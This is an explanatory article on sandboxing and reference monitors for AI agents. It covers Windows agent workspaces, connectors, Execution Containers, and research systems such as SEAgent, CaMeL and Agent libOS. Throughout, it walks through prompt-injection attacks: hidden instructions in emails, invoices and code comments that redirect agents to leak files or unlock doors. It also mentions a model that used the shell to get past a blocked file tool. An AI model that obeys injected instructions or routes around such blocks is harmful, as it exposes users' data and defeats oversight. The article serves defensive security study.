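An administrator first has to turn on the "Experimental agentic features" setting, which is off by default. Windows can then create a *standard account*, one without administrator rights, for each agent. The agent works in an *agent workspace*, which in the preview is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The agent can see and affect little on the user's desktop, and the user can keep working while it runs. As a side effect, a user who shuts down the PC while Copilot is busy may get a warning that "someone else is still using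 this PC", according to the known issues in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

Microsoft chose a session over a full virtual machine because a session uses fewer resources for common tasks. The agent and the user therefore share a kernel, including its drivers.

Apps that an agent opens also run under the agent's account. By default, the agent can start any app installed for all users, but an administrator can prevent this by installing an app only for specific users. A mail program normally keeps its settings and messages in its user's profile, so if the agent starts one, it should open without the owner's mailbox.

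This protects her mail only until she needs the agent to work on it. If she signs in to her webmail inside the workspace, a hidden instruction in a stranger's email could again make the agent forward the message from her bank. The mail server would accept the request because it came from her login, and Windows would allow it because the agent's account may use the network.

### Two requests for a file

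Each file and folder on Windows has an *access control list* (ACL) specifying which accounts may use it and how. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the program's account against the list.

Suppose the user asks an agent to add up her invoices, which are in a spreadsheet in her Documents folder. The agent's account has no access to that folder at first. But Documents is one of six folders that an agent may request, along with Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, so Windows asks the user. If she agrees, Windows gives the agent's account permission to read and write there, and the kernel lets it open the spreadsheet. She can also choose a standing answer for each agent in the settings:

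- "Allow always" lets the agent use the six folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" brings up the prompt at each request.
- "Never allow" refuses without asking.

Suppose one of the invoices contains a hidden instruction to copy the data file of the user's password manager from that app's private folder. The folder is inside her profile but isn't one of the six, so the standing answers don't apply to it. The agent's account isn't on the folder's ACL, so the kernel denies the request even if the instruction has completely misled the model. The agent could get in only if the user shared the folder herself.

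The same instruction could still do damage in Documents. The agent needed to read one spreadsheet, but it can read her tax return and overwrite her photographs, because the permission covers all six folders and includes write access. In the first preview, an agent could get this access without a separate prompt once an administrator turned on the general setting. In a later build, Microsoft added a separate access choice for each agent.

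### What a consent prompt can add

The file prompt protects the user only if she reads it and can tell a good request from a bad one. Microsoft's guide to the feature gives no figures for either, so the strength of this protection is unknown. There is reason to think it is weak, since Pirch and colleagues warned of approval fatigue among users of agents, and the Windows prompt has features that would encourage it.

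A user who runs an agent ten times a day with "Ask every time" may see 300 requests for the same folders in a month. If a hidden instruction caused one of them, it would be for the same permission as the other 299. She can stop the requests by choosing "Allow always", but then nobody checks the one caused by the hidden instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder's scepticism about remembered decisions applies here, though asking again is better only if the user still pays attention.

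The usual reply is that prompts should be few and tied to risk, as Apple intends with its confirmations for Siri. Windows could let an agent read a folder the user has chosen and ask again only before the agent overwrites or deletes something. It could also avoid a separate prompt by having the user pick the spreadsheet in an ordinary file dialog and giving the agent access to that file alone. Her choice would then serve as the permission and give the agent a capability in Hardy's sense.

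These changes would make each prompt more informative, but the user could still miss a wrong detail. Prompts are therefore better suited to the few decisions only the user can make, such as whether to send a payment, than to deciding which of a program's file accesses are safe.

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

If an agent running under the user's account deleted a contract from Documents, a log of file access would record the deletion as the user's. When the agent has a separate account, it can be identified from the log. Microsoft calls this *non-repudiation*, meaning that an observer can distinguish an agent's actions from the user's.

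A company's administrator may need to find out whether an employee or her agent copied a customer list. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an *Agent ID* for this purpose, along with event logs that record when agents use connectors.

The account shows which program acted but not why. A deletion the user requested and one that a hidden instruction caused would both appear under the agent's name. To tell them apart, an investigator would also need the conversation and the text the agent had read, as with Android's access history.

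### Connectors and the On-Device Registry

Clicking through a file manager is a slow way to find an invoice, so Windows also offers *agent connectors*, programs with functions that an agent can call. Connectors use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In MCP, the connector is a *server*, even if it runs on the same PC, and the app that runs the agent is the *host*.

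The host requests a list of tools from a connector, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the form of its arguments. If the model's output calls for a tool, the host sends the tool's name and arguments to the connector and passes the result back to the model. MCP standardises these messages, much as Android standardises calls to AppFunctions, but it doesn't establish whether a call is wise or whether the text in a result is trustworthy.

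Microsoft had earlier warned that developers write many MCP servers quickly and with little security review, and that without isolation a compromised agent could affect the user's whole session. In response, it created the *Windows On-Device Registry* (ODR), which agents use to find connectors and communicate with them. To appear in the registry under the standard policy, a connector must come in a signed package, declare the minimum capabilities it needs and run in a contained environment. The signature identifies the connector's publisher and lets Windows block the connector later, but it doesn't show that the code is free of bugs.

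Origin's *ODR* (2026) describes how a preview version handled a request, based on reverse engineering by the company's researchers. They found 11 connectors that came with Windows, including ones for searching files, launching apps and changing settings. A call to a connector went through these steps:

1. The host starts a program called Odr.exe and gives it the connector's name. The host never communicates with the connector directly.
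2. ODR works out which program is making the request. It collects the program's process ID, certificate and package name, and rejects some general-purpose programs, such as PowerShell, as clients.
3. It checks the connector's manifest and any policy the company has set.
4. It looks up whether this user has allowed this client to use this connector. If not, Windows asks her.
5. ODR starts the connector under a separate user account and passes messages in both directions.

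Windows keeps the user's answers in a database that only SYSTEM, the account for Windows' own services, can open. An agent therefore can't grant itself access by editing the database, as OpenClaw-style agents can by editing their settings. Origin also found log events for tool calls and for consent decisions. The consent events record the client, the connector and the outcome.

Like any mediator, ODR can identify only the program that made the call. When Origin's researchers launched it from a debugger, the prompt listed the debugger as the client.

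### Whose rights a connector uses

By default, a connector runs in a separate session under an agent account, so it doesn't have the rights of the user or the host. According to Microsoft, it has no direct access to the user's files, settings, stored credentials or open windows. It can use the internet, run programs in its own session, and read and write the agent's files. Origin found that the agent account was an ordinary one, so the protection comes from keeping it separate from the user's account.

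A connector that needs the user's files declares this in its package, and Windows asks the user for permission when a host uses the connector. The user's answer applies to the host, so every other connector that the host uses gets the same access.

Suppose her assistant has one connector that reads invoices and another that fetches the weather. When she allows file access for the invoices, the weather connector can also read her Documents folder. It has internet access for its forecasts, so a malicious one could upload her tax return without exploiting a bug. Android's consent sessions have a similar weakness because approval for one call extends to the next, but in Windows it extends to another developer's program.

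A connector that isn't malicious could do the same harm by acting as a confused deputy. Suppose the assistant also has a translation connector, which takes a document's path and sends the contents to a translation website. A hidden instruction in an invoice makes the model call the connector with the path of a bank statement. The connector can read that file because the user approved access for the invoices, and it uses this access on behalf of whoever wrote the instruction. Something similar happened to Hardy's compiler.

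Windows' own connectors can take file names in the same form. In the manifest Origin published, the File Explorer connector has a tool that looks up a file's details and takes one argument, a path declared as a string. Under Hardy's remedy, the host would instead pass a handle to the file the user picked. The translation connector could then work only on that file and would need no access to her folders.

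The System Settings connector can switch Windows between light and dark mode. Yet Microsoft contains this connector, like all of Windows' own, so it has no direct access to the user's settings. Presumably a component with more rights makes the change on request, and that component would have to limit which settings a connector can reach.

Developers can also avoid the separate account by packaging a connector as an MCP bundle, a simpler format that can't run contained. Microsoft keeps these bundles out of the registry unless the user turns on an option called "Reduce protections for agent connectors", which is meant for testing. People may still turn it on to get a popular connector working, since many developers already distribute their connectors as bundles or without registering them in Windows.

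### Stated principles and enforced rules

Microsoft published its principles for agents together with the previews, so readers can compare the two. The table covers the versions that Microsoft documented in late 2025 and Origin examined in March 2026.

| Stated principle | What the preview enforced |
|---|---|
| Users approve all requests for their data and all actions | Windows asks at first use, and "Allow always" ends the questions; Copilot Actions "may request" approval for sensitive steps |
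| Privileges are granular, specific and limited in time | One answer covers six folders, for reading and writing; one host's access extends to all its connectors |
| Agents have no more rights than the user who started them | Agents get standard accounts without administrator rights |
| Administrators and the system account have no special access to an agent | A client running as SYSTEM skips most of the registry's policy checks |
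| Windows can verify an agent's actions with a tamper-evident log | Separate accounts and event logs identify the agent; the documents don't explain how Windows would detect an altered log |

The exception for SYSTEM matters little in practice, because an attacker with that account already controls nearly everything on the PC. The first two rows matter more because, until Microsoft adds finer controls, a user who agrees to one task gives the agent much more access than the task needs. Microsoft presented the work as a preview and promised those controls before general release.

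Microsoft warns that prompt injection through a document or on-screen text can still lead an agent to leak data or install malware. The separate account only limits what such an agent can access.

Agents also keep access to folders that are open to every authenticated user, such as the public folders Windows provides for sharing files between accounts. If a family used these folders to exchange scanned passports, every agent on the PC could access the scans without a permission prompt.

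The setting for experimental features also applies to every user of the device, including those who never asked for an agent, though only an administrator can turn it on. The separate permissions for each agent reduce the effect of this, since each user still controls access to her own folders.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

A separate desktop suits an agent that clicks through apps, but it is more than a coding agent needs to run a short script. At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft presented a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that developers write one policy that lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and choose how strongly to isolate the agent. The system then enforces the policy from outside the agent.

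On 7 October 2026, MXC became generally available on Windows 11, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four kinds of container:

| Container | What separates the agent from the user | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A restricted process in the user's own session | Short pieces of generated code |
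| Session | An account, desktop and clipboard of its own | Long tasks and work in apps |
| Linux | A container in Windows' Linux subsystem | Linux development tools |
| Micro-VM (still experimental) | A small virtual machine enforced by the hardware | Riskier code |

The session container builds on the idea of the agent workspace. The process container is closer to Android's isolated process, but it holds the code an agent runs rather than the model. Holmwood (2026) reviewed the published source in June and reports in *MXC Internals* that on Windows the process container normally uses AppContainer, an existing sandbox whose processes start with almost no access. MXC creates the process suspended, attaches the restrictions and only then lets it run, so the agent's code never executes without them.

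MXC enforces file rules differently depending on the version of Windows. The preferred method passes the whole policy to the operating system in one call. On systems without that call, the standard build adds entries to the ACLs of the user's actual files and must later remove them. MXC records these changes so that it can clean up after a crash, since a leftover entry would keep a permission in place after the task had ended.

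Holmwood found that the source code doesn't show what rights the session container's new account has, because a then-unreleased Microsoft component sets them. Holmwood also found that when MXC shared a folder with an agent, Windows extended the permission to everything inside it, so sharing a whole drive would have exposed nearly all of the user's data. MXC's developers had added a filter that drops requests for the most dangerous folders. In their comments, they call it an emergency measure with known gaps and say the proper fix belongs in Windows.

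Microsoft's June documentation warned that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. Microsoft promised to correct those policies before general release. In 2025, by contrast, it had said that the agent workspace was built on boundaries it would defend with security fixes. Holmwood's review predates the October general release by four months. It describes how the isolation works but doesn't test whether an attacker could escape, so it doesn't show whether the October version deserves more trust.

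The October version has three modes. *Enforcement* blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. *Learning* also blocks it but records each attempt, so a developer can see what access the agent lacked. *Permissive* records the attempts and lets them through, subject to Windows' other protections. Developers rarely know in advance which files an agent will need, so these records help them apply least privilege. But if a hidden instruction redirects the agent during a trial run, the record will include the attacker's requests, and a developer who approves the whole list will allow them in the policy.

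Controls for companies arrived more slowly. Exame reports that the October release left out the identity features that separate an employee's activity from her agent's across a company's systems, as well as central policies through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing work computers. In November, *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) described the Intune controls as a preview. They can keep approved agents inside MXC and mark a PC with an unapproved agent as non-compliant, which cuts the PC off from company data. Microsoft (2026) says that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 service since May.

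GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex support MXC, and OpenClaw has adopted it. Microsoft says OpenClaw's gateway and the component that acts on the PC can now run inside a container on Windows. This should limit what a hijacked OpenClaw can do to the rest of the machine. But if all its skills share one container, they can still interfere with one another, as they did in Pirch and colleagues' tests of NemoClaw.

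### How Windows hosts its own models

The accounts and containers hold the agent and its tools. The model may run elsewhere, on a server or in another process on the PC. To run a model locally, developers can call Microsoft's AI APIs, which use models that come with Windows, or download an open model through Foundry Local. They can also run their own model with Windows ML, a runtime that uses the PC's processor, graphics chip or NPU.

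In October 2026, Microsoft added support for llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine, to Windows ML. According to JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026), the supported local models include Microsoft's MAI Code 1.1 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and an Nvidia model with more than 70 billion parameters will follow. At four bits per parameter, that model would need at least 35 gigabytes of memory, so several apps could hardly each load their own copy. They would have to share one, which again raises the problem of keeping their requests separate.

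Microsoft's two security posts on agents explain the boundary around an agent's actions but not the boundary around inference. They don't identify the process that runs Windows' built-in models or list its rights, whereas Android's source code does both for its inference service. If an app loads llama.cpp into its own process, the engine runs with the app's rights, as does a developer's own model in an iPhone app. JC lists LM Studio, a program for running models locally, among those that support MXC, but doesn't specify whether the container holds the model or only the tools the model calls.

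Windows is also gaining a router, HydraFusion, as part of a plan to split work between local models and the cloud. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that an experimental preview would be released in October. When a task goes to the cloud, the text of the user's documents may go with it. An ACL can stop the agent from opening a file, but it doesn't control which model receives the contents once the agent has read them.

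## Research systems that put a reference monitor under the agent

Several research systems try to control where data goes after an agent has read it, which an access control list cannot do. They put a reference monitor between the model and everything the model can affect. The monitor checks every access, and the model cannot alter it.

### Capabilities from KeyKOS to seL4

Most of these systems borrow from operating systems built on capabilities, which are handles that carry the right to use a resource. The kernel checks only the handle, not the account the program runs under, so a program without a handle cannot even request the resource. A program that holds a handle can usually pass on a weaker copy, such as one that permits reading but not writing.

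Hardy, who described the confused deputy, also worked on KeyKOS and published its design in 1985. KeyKOS was an operating system built entirely around capabilities. EROS brought the same approach to ordinary PC processors in the 1990s, and its developers aimed to show that a capability system could be fast. Capsicum, from 2010, added capabilities to Unix. A program opens the files it needs and then enters *capability mode*, in which it can use the descriptors it holds but can no longer open anything by name. An inference engine could load its weights this way and then permanently give up access to the file system.

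seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that contains only the few functions that cannot run elsewhere, and it controls access through capabilities. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, put its size at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. That is small enough for what Anderson's panel wanted and could not get from GCOS, a complete check. Klein and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that the C code behaves as its specification requires for every possible input, which rules out errors such as buffer overflows. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops a process from reading or changing anything for which it has no capability.

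The original proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly. It does not cover timing leaks, the programs that run on top of the kernel (which on seL4 include the device drivers), or the choice of who gets which capability. If someone gives an email agent the capability to send mail, seL4 will correctly let it send the bank's message to a stranger.

### A right that lasts for one task

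An ordinary capability specifies a resource but not a purpose. In AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues propose tying each right to a task. Before an agent starts, a *manifest* lists the documents it may read, the places it may write to, the tools it may use and the points at which a person must confirm. A program called Weaver then builds an environment that contains only functions for the listed items. A right to use the network, for example, covers one domain, path, type of request and type of data, up to a fixed budget.

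For "Summarise this email", the manifest could list one message as input and the screen as output. The environment would then contain no function for sending mail, so the agent could not carry out the hidden instruction to forward the bank's message.

AgenticOS is a conceptual proposal with no implementation or evaluation, so nobody knows how well it would work or how much it would slow an agent down. Ordinary software could not run inside it unmodified. The agent submits the manifest, but the security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. Zhao and colleagues do discuss an agent that declares "data analysis" and then scans the network, which they call *intent drift*. Because no analysis can establish the purpose of arbitrary code, they would rely on restricted programming languages, monitoring and human confirmation.

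### Checking each operation in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a working system with a similar aim. It runs as a library in an ordinary Python process and is meant for agents that change themselves by loading skills, writing new tools or starting helper agents. A skill in OpenClaw can replace a trusted tool and run with the user's rights, whereas a new skill or tool in Agent libOS changes what the model can request but does not add to what the runtime permits.

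The policy has several parts. A capability records a resource, the permitted operations, an expiry date, a number of uses, and whether to allow, refuse or ask. A separate task manifest sets a ceiling on what the agent may do during the current job. The runtime carries out an operation only if every condition holds:

**permitted = live process AND capability AND within the task's ceiling AND policy or human approval AND budget AND a defined operation**

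All the conditions must hold, so a user's approval cannot make up for a missing capability, and a broad capability does not let the agent go beyond a narrow task.

A further check applies to operations that send data out. The runtime labels data by sensitivity, owner and trustworthiness. When a model works from several inputs, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among them. A register that the model cannot edit lists the destinations, or *sinks*. By default, a sink missing from the register may receive only data of normal sensitivity. For some sinks, a person can approve a release of more sensitive data, but the approval covers one exact payload and works once.

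Suppose a coding agent has read a file containing a secret key, and a hidden instruction tells it to push that file to an outside server through Git, the version-control program:

1. The model calls the push function and names a server. It can choose only from servers already set up for this repository, because the function accepts neither a web address nor free-form Git options.
2. The runtime identifies the actual repository and server, then checks the agent's capability, the task's ceiling and the budget.
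3. It compares the labels on the data with what that server may receive. The key is too sensitive, so the request stops here unless the server's entry permits a release and a person approves it.
4. If the push may go ahead, the runtime records it in a database and reserves any one-time permissions before it contacts the server.
5. Immediately before sending, it checks again that the permissions, the destination and the state of the repository have not changed. Trail of Bits found cases in OpenClaw where a program checked one resource and then acted on another, and this step guards against that.
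6. It records the outcome as a success, a failure or unknown. If the computer crashes partway through, the runtime does not simply repeat the push, because the first attempt may have worked.

The trusted code is far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement. It includes the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system, the runtime and every component that does the file, Git or network work. Zhang does not claim that Agent libOS is a kernel-grade sandbox. If the agent has permission to run a native program, that program can run Git directly with all the user's rights, and none of the steps above apply. Zhang recommends containers or small virtual machines for such programs.

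Zhang's main test used 33 scripted tasks. The scripts requested forbidden actions directly, so the test measured whether the runtime blocked them and not whether a model would fall for an injection. Three simpler setups ran the same scripts:

| Setup | Tasks completed | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly | 90.9% | 39.4% | 20 of 29 |
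| Tools behind a confirmation step | 93.9% | 39.4% | 20 of 64 |
| Tools filtered by category | 72.7% | 39.4% | 20 of 29 |
| Agent libOS | 100% | 100% | 0 of 119 |

Zhang deliberately left protections out of the three simpler setups, so the table shows what those protections add but not how a rival product would perform. Removing individual checks from Agent libOS is more informative. Two unauthorised effects got through without the isolation between memory areas, and one got through without the limits on helper agents. Removing approval at the point of each operation let none through, so either the other checks covered the same cases or no script depended on that approval.

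In 12 further runs, a real model did longer jobs, such as issuing a refund through a customer portal that contained an injected instruction. All 12 runs were safe and completed the job. This is a small sample, and a system that failed one run in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. Zhang did not run the same jobs without the monitor, so the model may have ignored the injections by itself. Zhang also did not measure overhead and makes no claim about speed. All these results come from the system's developer.

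### Rules about where information has been

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy applies whatever an individual program or its owner would prefer. Their system, SEAgent, decides whether a tool may run by looking at the path that information took to reach it. It has four components:

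- The *System View* is a graph of the current request. Users, agents, tools and databases are points on it, and an arrow shows each transfer of information.
- The *Policy Database* holds the rules.
- The *Decision Engine* compares the graph with the rules before each tool runs.
- *SEMemory* selects what the agent carries over from earlier requests.

The rules refer to labels rather than to individual tools. A tool's labels specify whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they contain personal data.

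Each rule has three lines, which give an action (deny, ask or allow), a path through the graph and a condition on the labels. For example, one rule meant to stop data theft by email denies any path, direct or indirect, from a tool labeled as both personal data and high sensitivity to the tool that sends email.

Applied to the email example, the rule works like this:

1. The user asks for a summary, and SEAgent draws an arrow from her to the agent.
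2. The agent calls the mailbox tool, which returns the stranger's email, and then calls it again for the bank's message. SEAgent draws arrows from the agent to the tool and back.
3. The model follows the hidden instruction and calls send_email. SEAgent adds this call to the graph before the tool runs.
4. The Decision Engine finds a path from the mailbox to send_email. If the mailbox tool carries the two labels in the rule, it blocks the call and warns the user.

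The same rule would block the user's own request to forward the message to her accountant, because the path is identical. If an administrator changed "deny" to "ask", the user could choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception for that path. Unless the exception also specifies the recipient, the hidden instruction could use it too.

If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system do the opposite and refuse anything not explicitly permitted, a principle they called *fail-safe defaults*. SEAgent's default avoids breaking ordinary tasks, but it lets through any attack that the rule writers did not foresee.

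The trusted parts are the Decision Engine, the rules, the labels and the tools, which Ji and colleagues assume come from a trustworthy supplier. SEMemory also contains a language model, which can only select past entries, not rewrite them. SEAgent restores the arrows that belong to each entry, so old text keeps its history. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its rights only when hostile input prompts it to. They therefore leave out models that misbehave on their own, though a rule may still catch some of what such a model does.

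Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each tool under a separate model. They used two collections of prompt-injection tests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and extended InjecAgent with attacks hidden in a database that the agent searches. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
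|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, misuse of a tool | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% in its planner, 3–6% in its isolated parts | 0% |

SEAgent had little room to improve on IsolateGPT against ordinary injection, and the large difference between them is in the database attacks. Ji and colleagues give a worked example of an attack between agents instead of a benchmark. A search agent from an unverified source asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the unlocking because the path starts at an untrusted agent.

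A system that refused every request would also score 0%, so these results should be read alongside a measure of useful work. Ji and colleagues measured this on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish under the rules that stopped the attacks. On API-Bank tasks rewritten as single requests, SEAgent made 68–75% of tool calls correctly and the unprotected agent 63–79%, and neither was consistently better.

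With SEMemory switched on, average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. On tasks with two tools it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, though Ji and colleagues call the average drop modest. Time per task rose from about 1.9 seconds to between 3.1 and 5.8 seconds. The increase comes from the memory model, since the policy checks took only 3 to 6 milliseconds in another test. That test used several agents and ran without labels or enforcement, so its good task scores are no evidence that the rules don't interfere with legitimate work. Ji and colleagues, like Zhang, ran all the tests of their own system.

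SEAgent blocked two legitimate API-Bank tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which had an "unfiltered" label, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would let an attacker's text through.

### CaMeL keeps a record for each value

SEAgent gives the mailbox tool the same labels whether a message comes from the bank or from a stranger. CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), instead attaches to each value a record of its origin. This is a form of *information-flow control*, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

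CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but cannot call tools. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program. The interpreter records each value's source and who may read it, and a value computed from two others inherits both records. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

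For the request "Send my latest bank statement to my accountant. Her address is in her last email," the privileged model writes a program that fetches the statement, finds the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the statement. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads the email. The instruction can still change the extracted address, so a policy could require that bank statements go only to addresses from the user's contacts. The interpreter would then refuse to send the statement or ask the user, because its record shows that the address came from the text of an email.

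In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee covers actions that break the policy but not false text, so a summary could still contain a fraudster's telephone number.

Ji and colleagues independently tested CaMeL. In their test case, a householder asks the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The attacker adds a line to the message with a different ID. CaMeL follows the correct plan of reading the message and then granting access, but grants it to the attacker. They describe this as a bypass, though their account covers CaMeL's two models and not its policies. A policy that rejected IDs taken from messages would have stopped the attacker but also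 shut out the daughter, since both IDs came from the same message and have the same recorded source.

Later work has changed how labels spread. In a strict scheme, an agent that reads one untrusted page must treat everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, and soon can do very little. Fides, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), gives a formal account of how labels pass through an agent's planner. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that finds which inputs influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so the result can have a less restrictive label.

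Agent libOS keeps the strictest label and makes exceptions only through one-time releases. Unlike CaMeL, it does not hold the agent to a fixed plan. The agent can change its plan after reading a web page, which many useful tasks require, but a hidden instruction on the page can then redirect it to any action its permissions allow.

### AgentKernel's link to the operating system

A monitor that checks the arguments of a tool call cannot control what the tool does next. A tool called to read one file may start another program that reads a hundred. The operating system's kernel can stop the second program, but it cannot detect that the instruction came from a stranger's message. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of check.

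AgentKernel has four parts, called Identity, Perception, Cognition and Execution. The agent reaches models, tools and storage only through three adapters that AgentKernel controls. Zou and colleagues use the example of a comment on a proposed code change, with a hidden instruction to deploy malicious code:

1. Identity verifies which agent delegated the review. It uses signed credentials and keeps the signing keys away from the agents.
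2. Perception tags the comment as external. It then looks for known attack phrases, passes the text to a small classifier model and checks the conversation for a gradual attack.
3. If the instruction gets through, Cognition stores any summary of the comment with an untrusted label, so that a later session does not retrieve it as an established fact.
4. When the agent calls the deployment tool, Execution compares the request with the permissions of the agent and the tool. If fixed rules cannot settle the matter, it consults another model, which can bring in a person.
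5. Before the tool starts, Execution installs a list of permitted files and network addresses in the Linux kernel through *eBPF*, a feature for running small, restricted programs there. The list also applies to any program the tool starts. Execution pauses a process that departs from it.
6. Afterwards, Execution compares the record of what happened with the agent's plan, which exposes any action that the model claimed but never performed.

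The policy combines permissions from several parties:

**effective permissions = developer's limit ∩ operator's limit ∩ limit for the current context**

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions in all three sets count. If the developer's limit allows a test server and a public server but the operator's allows only the test server, the tool can reach only the test server. A careless operator cannot exceed the developer's limit, because AgentKernel checks that limit against a signed credential.

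Zou and colleagues apply the same rule when several skills work together, where it seems too strict. If one skill can only read mail and another can only write to the calendar, they share no permissions, so the rule, taken literally, would leave a workflow that copies an invitation into the calendar with no rights. Giving each step its own permissions would avoid this, but the system would then have to control what passes between the steps.

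The trusted code consists of a remote registry that issues identities, the local AgentKernel software, the adapters, the eBPF part of Linux and the cryptographic routines. Zou and colleagues do not claim that it is small. Their argument also depends on the agent having no route to a model, a tool or a file except through AgentKernel. Developers can easily leave another route open, as in Gemini CLI, where the model used the shell to write a file that the file tool had blocked. On macOS and Windows, AgentKernel would need a substitute for eBPF.

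Zou and colleagues support the design with a security argument rather than an experiment. They report no baseline, attack success rate, task success rate or overhead, and they have postponed formal proofs. They compare AgentKernel with six other systems, but they assigned the ratings themselves from public documentation, and AgentKernel gets the top rating in every row. AgentKernel is more detailed than AgenticOS, but both are supported only by written arguments.

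### A permitted action may still be unwanted

Suppose the user asks her agent to answer her email while she is out, which requires it to read strangers' messages and send replies. One message asks which days she will be away next month. She wants the agent to answer if the sender is a friend who waters her plants, but not if the sender is a burglar using a friendly tone. The tool, the source of the data and the form of the reply are the same in both cases, so rules about permissions, paths and labels would either allow both replies or block both.

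Ji and colleagues define *T(q)* as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request *q*. They say an agent exceeds its privileges whenever it takes an action outside *T(q)*. A monitor with access to *T(q)* could stop every such action, but they acknowledge that *T(q)* is often unknown in advance.

Each system uses an approximation of what the user wants. AgenticOS uses a declared task, SEAgent uses general rules about paths, and CaMeL uses a plan drawn from the user's own words. CaMeL's plan is probably the closest, but it works poorly for a request such as "Do what my boss asks in this email", because the necessary steps are in the email, which is untrusted text.

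The designers mostly accept this limit. Zhang writes that an injection may still lead an agent to a harmful action that the policy permits, and claims only to restrict the effects that pass through the runtime. Zou and colleagues classify a poor decision within the policy as a reliability problem and exclude it from their security claims. This fairly defines what a monitor must do, but it doesn't protect the user if a permitted action gives the burglar her dates.

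Zhao and colleagues propose sending risky or irreversible actions to a person for approval and recording who approved what. That person may know the right answer, and the approach works as long as she gets few enough requests to read them, but in this case she has gone out so that she doesn't have to.

A system can also use a model to judge whether an action fits the request, as Chrome's critic does. Such a model can be wrong, and hostile text can influence it. Agent libOS has an optional classifier, off by default, that can prevent an automatic approval or call for human review but cannot grant a missing permission. If an attacker deceives it, the agent still has only the permissions that the fixed rules allow. AgentKernel also settles most cases with fixed rules and uses a model for the rest.

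### Who writes the policy

Writing down what an agent may do takes work, even when everyone agrees on it. SEAgent shows how labels can reduce that work. Ji and colleagues needed only four rules for all their attack tests, because a rule about "sensitive tools" covers any tool with that label. But someone had to label the tools, which meant 400 decisions for InjecAgent's 80 tools with five labels each. A marketplace for agent skills would need far more. Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels and a person correct them. One wrong label can undermine every rule that uses it, as the Wikipedia case illustrates.

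A tool's developer knows best what access the tool needs, and AgentKernel starts from what the developer declares. A malicious developer gains nothing by declaring too little, because the kernel blocks undeclared access. Developers are more tempted to declare too much, since that avoids errors and complaints. The operator has to notice and remove the excess, but has less time than the developer and knows less about the tool.

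A model could write a separate policy for each request. The research system Conseca matches policies to the purpose of a task. Progent, as Zhang describes it, applies a policy change automatically if it can verify that the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and asks for approval before widening them. A mistaken restriction may break the task, but it cannot leak the mailbox. The model that writes the initial policy should not have read any untrusted text, for the same reason that CaMeL's planner reads only the user's request.

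Ji and colleagues expect that specialised models will eventually produce both labels and rules. They also defend fixed labels, because people can predict and audit the resulting decisions. Zhao and colleagues would let agents draft new skills and their manifests during development, but require analysis, tests and a signature before anyone could use them. This moves the work from the user to a reviewer, much as an app store does.

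Agent libOS shows how much work it can take to restrict a single tool. Git accepts so many options, helper programs and settings that a rule permitting "git" permits almost anything. Zhang therefore replaced general access to Git with a set of narrow operations tied to one repository. These operations turn off the scripts that Git can run automatically, refuse configurations that call outside programs and treat every file name as plain data, even one that looks like an option. The set also omits common commands such as "clone".

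Nobody will do this for every skill on a marketplace, but an operating-system vendor could do it for a short list of actions that cause most of the serious harm, such as sending a message, paying someone or deleting a file. Apple has started doing this with its App Intents schemas.
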